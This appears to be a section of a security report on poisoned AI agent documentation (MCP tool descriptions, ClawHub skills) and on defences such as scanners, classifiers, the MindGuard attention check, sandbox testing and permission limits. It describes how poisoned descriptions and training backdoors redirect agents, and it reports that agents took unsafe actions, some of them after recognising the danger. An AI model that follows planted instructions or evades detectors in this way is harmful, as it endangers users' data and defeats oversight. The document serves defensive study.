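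Limiting crowd-sourced documentation seems more practical than banning it. A developer could use official and synthetic specifications for most of the data and cap the number of examples from each contributed server. In the shop experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, 40 poisoned trajectories had no effect and 100 were enough, so a cap of 50 would have kept a single bad server below the number that worked. For Toucan's 495 servers, that cap would leave at most 24,750 examples, about a fifth of the number Xu and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Other attacks may need fewer examples, and an attacker could publish several servers under different names. Applying the cap to each verified domain would make that more expensive than applying it to each GitHub account, since accounts are free.

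## Review and detection

The fifth premise was that defenders would probably miss a poisoned entry. Any check can be judged by its recall, the share of malicious entries it catches, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless entries it flags. Most published measurements of these rates are for skills, so they may not carry over to MCP tool descriptions or API pages.

### Human review

A human reader can judge whether an entry makes sense as a whole. If a weather skill requests the user's email password, a reviewer can see that it doesn't need one, even if nothing on the page resembles a known attack. ClawHub's largely automated audits are meant to make the same judgement. OpenClaw explains that an audit compares a skill's name, stated purpose, requested authority and content, and that powerful behaviour isn't automatically bad.

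Few registries have a person read an entry closely before publishing it. Anthropic automatically scans connectors (MCP servers that people can add to Claude) and by default lists them as "Community", which means it hasn't reviewed them in depth. It tests every tool in connectors it labels "Verified", but warns that this "isn't a security audit" and that developers can change their tools afterwards. The official MCP Registry removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. A misleading description of a working tool doesn't clearly fit any of those categories.

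Registries depend on users to report problems. OpenClaw says ClawHub accepts reports of misleading metadata and suspicious installation instructions, but few users leave any sign that they have examined a skill. Xiong and Zhang (2026) crawled ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June 2026 for *After the Party* and found that 77.9% had no stars or comments. Some people may have read these skills carefully without leaving either.

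PyPI has a more active community. It processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). Even a few hours can be too long for a popular package. PyPI (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the malicious upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, and 40–50% of these fetched the latest version automatically. At that rate, about 90,000 to 150,000 installations would have fetched the malicious version. PyPI now lets reports from trusted people trigger an automatic quarantine.

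Reviewers' time is the main limit. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. PyPI was already removing about 20 malicious packages a week, which at a minute each took up all of that time. This explains why administrators considered even a 0.01% false-alarm rate too high, although it would have meant only two false alarms in 20,000 weekly releases.

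### Pattern scanners

A pattern scanner compares a file with a list of warning signs, such as commands that delete files or the addresses of known malware sites. It is fast and can show which line triggered an alarm. But it can't determine the purpose of that line. A command that copies private files to another computer, for example, could be part of a theft or a legitimate backup. A harmful instruction in plain English may not match anything on the list.

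*MalSkillBench* (2026) tests detectors on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, raised four false alarms but caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills. Snyk's scanner caught 28.7% and raised 82 false alarms. The most balanced detector caught 86.6% but raised 620 false alarms.

The detectors' ranking was almost the reverse on malicious skills from real registries, with VirusTotal among the best. This fits Snyk's finding that real malicious skills have so far mostly delivered ordinary malware. The real samples may also favour existing scanners, because researchers can only collect attacks that somebody has already found.

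A scanner's results also depend on how many warning signs it requires before calling a skill malicious. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) report that Cisco's scanner caught 91% of 80 malicious skills but flagged 55% of 60 benign ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a local configuration of the same scanner caught 6.5% of malicious skills and flagged 0.4% of benign ones. The test skills differed too, so the cut-off may not explain the whole gap, but a clean result from Cisco's scanner could mean very different things depending on the cut-off.

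Some registries add a language model that reads the skill and gives a verdict. In *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026) compared such verdicts with VirusTotal's on ClawHub, where they had collected 26,502 skills. Of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, the model judged about 20% benign. The comparison doesn't show which was right, because the model may have recognized legitimate uses or missed malware in the code. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict ClawHub's risk labels from what a publisher submits. The best was right 72.6% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of risky and safe skills. Because it was trained on ClawHub's labels, it would also have learned any mistakes in them.

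Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The registry's language-model scanner caught 61.1% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, VirusTotal caught 25.1% and a pattern scanner caught 21.7%. The reviewers would have flagged 24.2% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. "Deserved a closer look" is much broader than "malicious", which makes this an especially poor test of VirusTotal, since it looks for malware. The estimates also apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover.

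### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a fixed list. *SkillScreen*, from October 2026, is the most informative test of this approach because it separates new kinds of attack from new sources of skills. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter language model to read a skill's main text file together with the statement "This AI agent skill is malicious." The model produces three raw scores, for whether the text supports the statement (z₁), contradicts it (z₂) or does neither (z₃). The final score is

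s = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

which always lies between 0 and 1. A skill goes to a human reviewer if s reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms.

The researchers used the 9,740 skills in MaliciousSkillBench whose text was available, which come from 11 sources, including public marketplaces and sets of attacks that researchers wrote for testing. The benchmark groups malicious skills with similar structure into 4,575 families. In one split, no malicious family appears in both the training and test data, although the benign skills in both come from the same sources. In another, all the test skills come from three sources that are absent from the training data.

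| | New attack families: recall / false alarms | New sources: recall / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 95.6% / 3.3% | 97.3% / 36.0% |
| ModernBERT-large, another trained model | 96.0% / 4.1% | 94.1% / 54.8% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 94.6% / 8.9% | 95.6% / 62.4% |
| GPT-5.5, given only instructions | 72.1% / 0.7% | 42.8% / 0.9% |
| SkillSpector, Nvidia's pattern scanner | 10.5% / 0.7% | 1.3% / 1.8% |

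These results use each detector's default threshold. To catch 99% of the attacks, SkillScreen would have to flag 22.6% of benign skills in the first split and 50.5% in the second.

On skills from new sources, the trained models still caught nearly all the attacks but raised many more false alarms, because they had learned what harmless skills look like from a narrow sample. In the source split, 165 of the 169 benign skills used to set SkillScreen's threshold came from a single collection. One of the new benign sources describes security tools, so it naturally mentions attacks. The other consists of pairs made from one template, in which the harmless and malicious versions differ only in their commands. SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmless versions, while GPT-5.5 flagged none.

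GPT-5.5 and SkillSpector had the opposite problem, raising few false alarms but catching far fewer attacks. The attacks in the new sources were probably harder to recognize from the evidence these detectors use. Unfamiliarity with the new sources can't be the reason, because neither detector was trained on the benchmark's other sources. Some skills in the benchmark are malicious because of code in other files, which a detector that reads only the main text can't find.

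SkillScreen's recall on new sources may be inflated, because 38% of the malicious test skills belonged to families that also appear in the training data. The classifier also has no access to bundled code or linked pages, so it would have missed the instructions that AIR changed on its own website.

Running such a classifier takes little compute. SkillScreen scored 1,000 skills in about 4.5 minutes on part of one graphics processor. At that rate, it would take about 12 days to score the 3.8 million skill files that Destefanis and colleagues collected, but reading the flagged files would take far longer.

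### Inspecting the agent's decisions

The checks described so far examine documentation before an agent uses it. MindGuard examines the agent's decision to call a tool, before the call runs. It uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier parts of its context as it writes each word. In *MINDGUARD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed that a tool's description receives a lot of attention when it influences a call and very little when it doesn't.

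MindGuard first removes words that attract attention whatever their meaning. It then adds up the squared attention weights between the call and each part of the context to get an influence, w. For every tool that the agent did not call, it computes

α = w(uncalled tool) / [w(user's request) + w(called tool)]

When a user asks to send an email, the request and the email tool's description should account for most of the influence. A large α for the weather tool suggests that its description has interfered. MindGuard then blocks the call and identifies the weather tool as the likely cause.

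Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the check on calls from MCPTox and on harmless calls from another dataset, using open models with up to about 14 billion parameters. On MCPTox, it classified 95.3% of calls correctly on average. When it detected an attack, it identified the right tool 98.6% of the time. The check added less than a second.

For Qwen3-8b without reasoning, a threshold of 0.5 caught 97.1% of attacks and flagged 1.5% of calls from clean contexts. An agent may make dozens of calls in a session, and if false alarms were independent, 50 calls would have a 53% chance of producing at least one. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false alarms on clean contexts and still caught 91.2% of attacks. The sample had only 68 successful attacks and 479 clean calls, so the true false-alarm rate at the higher threshold could be as high as about 0.6%.

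MindGuard needs the model's internal attention weights, so a customer who rents a closed model can't use it, though the company that runs the model could. It also treats influence from the called tool's own description as legitimate. It wouldn't flag a weather tool whose schema required information the tool doesn't need, or whose promotional wording persuaded the agent to choose it. The MindGuard paper acknowledges that attention isn't strictly causal and that the method can't guarantee detection.

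### Screening training examples

A training pipeline can check the documentation it collects, the trajectories it produces, or both. Trajectories show what the teacher model did, which is better evidence of harm than a suspicious sentence that the teacher ignored. Detection has worked poorly so far. The guardrail models in *Malice in Agentland* missed most of the poisoned examples in nearly every test, and functional filters like Toucan's don't test for malice.

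A check like MindGuard's might work better here than in commercial products. Many pipelines use open models as teachers, so the pipeline developers already have access to the attention weights and could discard any trajectory in which an uncalled tool had too much influence. Nobody seems to have tried this. The check wouldn't help with data from a closed teacher, or with a teacher that already has a backdoor and can misbehave without a poisoned description.

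### Testing the finished model

Developers can also give a trained agent risky material and watch what it does. For *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) selected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces, including 139 that were plainly malicious and 124 that could be safe or dangerous depending on what the user had authorized. They paired each skill with a harmless task that an agent could complete safely, then ran the tasks in a sandbox with 13 models and three coding agents.

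Every combination of model and agent framework took unsafe actions. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, at 17.1%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI, at 52.9%. Some agents recognized a danger but acted anyway, or warned the user only after the damage.

These tests are good at measuring how an agent responds to a bad skill, but a backdoor activates only when its trigger appears. Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 realistic inputs. A developer who ran 10,000 random tests would have about a 90% chance of missing it. A trigger that occurs naturally on the target's computers, like the ordinary one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, would be easier to find by accident. Testing on realistic machines would therefore be more useful than repeating a standard benchmark.

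### Skills that are harmless separately

A skill that can read private files but not send them might pass review, and so might one that can contact outside servers but not read files. An agent with both skills can send private files to an outside server, a risk that a registry would miss if it reviewed each entry separately.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,520 ClawHub skills, of which 651 passed its check individually. The paper's scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills as risky combinations. A person then reviewed 200 of the scanner's findings, and after weighting for how common each type was, only 18.2% were real risks. Under the paper's assumptions, this implies that about 4% of the pairs were risky.

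However, a risky pair isn't an attack. In one set of trials, the researchers asked agents outright to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 made at least the download call every time, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after downloading, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, agents complied most often when no skills were installed. Coding agents can usually read files and use the internet already, so for them the pair may add little danger.

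Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, give stronger evidence that combinations matter. They considered an attacker who publishes no skill and only plants text that someone else's benign skill will later read. The agent may then pass that text to a more powerful skill. Among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean, they found 612 dangerous chains, which worked in 79.2% of tests on average across three agent frameworks and three models. A separate scanner had rated every skill in the chain safe in 13.7% of cases. In the rest, it had raised a concern about at least one skill, so reviewing skills individually has some value against this risk.

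A registry can't test every combination of skills, because ClawHub's 65,175 listings form more than two billion pairs. The software that runs an agent only has to check the skills its user has installed. Twenty skills form 190 pairs, and the checker that Wang, Qian and colleagues built takes less than a millisecond per installation.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Snyk's audit, for example, found 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984. If we assume for simplicity that the other 3,908 were harmless, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 72 malicious skills and 195 harmless ones.

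- It catches 0.95 × 76, or about 72 malicious skills, and misses about 4.
- It wrongly flags 0.05 × 3,908, or about 195 harmless skills.
- It flags about 267 skills in total, of which 27% are malicious.

In general, if p is the share of entries that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

ESET's estimate is much lower, at about one malicious skill in 300. At that rate, only 6% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The next table applies measured rates to the 3,984 skills.

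| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed detector | 72 | 195 | 27% |
| SkillScreen, new attack families | 73 | 129 | 36% |
| SkillScreen, set to catch 99% | 75 | 821 | 8% |
| SkillScreen, new sources | 74 | 1,407 | 5% |

The numbers for a real registry would depend on how closely it resembled the benchmark. Still, in the third row, reviewers catch two or three more malicious skills than with SkillScreen's default setting, but have to read almost 700 more harmless ones. Huang, Quan and colleagues therefore present the 99% setting as a way to decide what people should read, not as an alarm.

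Each false alarm in a registry takes up a reviewer's time or delays an honest publisher. At five minutes each, the assumed detector's 267 flags would take about 22 hours to review, and the 1,481 flags in the last row would take about 123 hours. Tired reviewers may also start to approve flagged skills without reading them properly.

Alarms can be accurate even when attacks are rare. *MalGuard* (2025) reports a scan of 64,348 PyPI packages that flagged 144. Reviewers confirmed 113 of those (78%) as malicious, although fewer than one in 500 of the scanned packages was known to be malicious. The share was this high because the false-alarm rate was only about 0.05%, far below SkillScreen's 3.3%. The difference may be that malicious code is easier to distinguish from legitimate code than malicious instructions are from legitimate ones.

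The right limit on false alarms also depends on the number of items scanned. *One Detector Fits All* limited false alarms to 0.1% for PyPI, which gave PyPI's maintainers about two a day to check. For a company that used 1,596 packages, a 10% limit still produced an average of only 1.24 a day.

A training pipeline can tolerate more false alarms than either, because nobody has to investigate them. A developer who discarded everything the assumed detector flagged would lose 5% of the legitimate skills in the dataset. Even the 21% loss at SkillScreen's stricter setting seems modest compared with the K2 Team's selection, which removed more than 90% of one collection of skills for reasons unrelated to security.

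Discarding flagged skills has two drawbacks, however. Detectors tend to flag skills that handle passwords or describe security work, so a model trained without them might become worse at such tasks. The four malicious skills that the assumed detector missed could also have a large effect despite being few, because a pipeline may turn one entry into thousands of trajectories.

### Using several checks

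The best argument for combining checks is that they miss different skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared VirusTotal, a pattern scanner and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one of them, 81.9% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub had judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Of the skills judged merely suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. A registry that dropped VirusTotal or SkillSpector would lose most of its warnings about one of these two categories.

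These figures show that the scanners disagree, but they don't measure accuracy. ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model that was given the scanners' results, and several of the researchers work for Nvidia, which makes SkillSpector.

Truong-Le and colleagues tested a combined system. A language model that read only a skill's text scored 0.70 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Adding records of what happened when an agent tried the skill in a sandbox raised the score to 0.85, and adding pattern matches raised it to 0.89. The full system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and raised five false alarms on 60 benign ones. Cisco's scanner, with its optional language model, had the same recall but raised 40 false alarms.

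That is a large improvement, but the combined system still missed 15% of the attacks. If its rates held for Snyk's 3,984 skills, it would catch about 65 of the 76 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 326 others, so only one alarm in six would be correct.

More checks don't automatically solve this. In data from Koc and colleagues, 52.8% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, which is too many to review, while only 0.69% were flagged by all three. Huang, Quan and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Using GPT-5.5 to filter SkillScreen's alarms on new sources would have removed most false alarms but reduced recall to 42.7%.

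A more fundamental reason not to rely on layered checks is that attackers can look for methods that evade all of them. Two checks that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only 0.25% if their misses were independent. But attackers don't choose their methods at random, and many scanners are public, so a patient attacker can find out in advance what they flag. PyPI's maintainers told Vu and colleagues that a sophisticated attacker could always defeat automated checks. They wanted such checks mainly for frequent, low-effort attacks.

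Layered screening is worth having because it can make ordinary malware in a registry much less common. For the fifth premise, this means defenders would probably catch many careless attacks but would be much more likely to miss plausible text that contains no malicious code, particularly if its author only wanted to get it into a training set. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes ClawHub's audits as strong signals but no guarantee that a release is free of risk.

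### Limits on permissions

Permissions can reduce the harm from an attack that every check has missed. For example, a weather tool needs to contact one weather service, but it doesn't need to read files, run commands or send email. If the software around the agent enforces these limits, a poisoned tool description may still lead the agent to try to read a private file, but the attempt will fail.

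Hu, Shang and Zhang recommend several such measures for skills, including sandboxes, lists of permitted actions and access keys that work only for one purpose. Wang, Qian and colleagues recommend isolating each skill's capabilities, so that installing two skills doesn't automatically give the agent the combined powers of both.

A permission limit, unlike a scanner, can stop an attack without recognizing it, whether the agent has read a poisoned description or has a backdoor from its training. A rule that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have blocked both the malicious download in the pretraining experiment and the data leaks in *Malice in Agentland*, provided the attacker's server wasn't approved and the agent couldn't change the rule.

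Strict limits are inconvenient because many skills need broad access. Xiong and Zhang found signs that 58% of the readable skills on ClawHub run commands and 57% use the network. Some of these skills could probably work with less access, but a coding agent that can't run commands isn't very useful. Asking the user to approve every exception would bring back approval fatigue.

Permissions also can't prevent misuse of access that the task requires. An agent that handles email must be able to send it, so a poisoned description could still change the recipient. The software could show the full address and require the user to confirm it whenever it isn't in their contacts. Permissions can't prevent a false weather forecast either, because giving one requires no special access.
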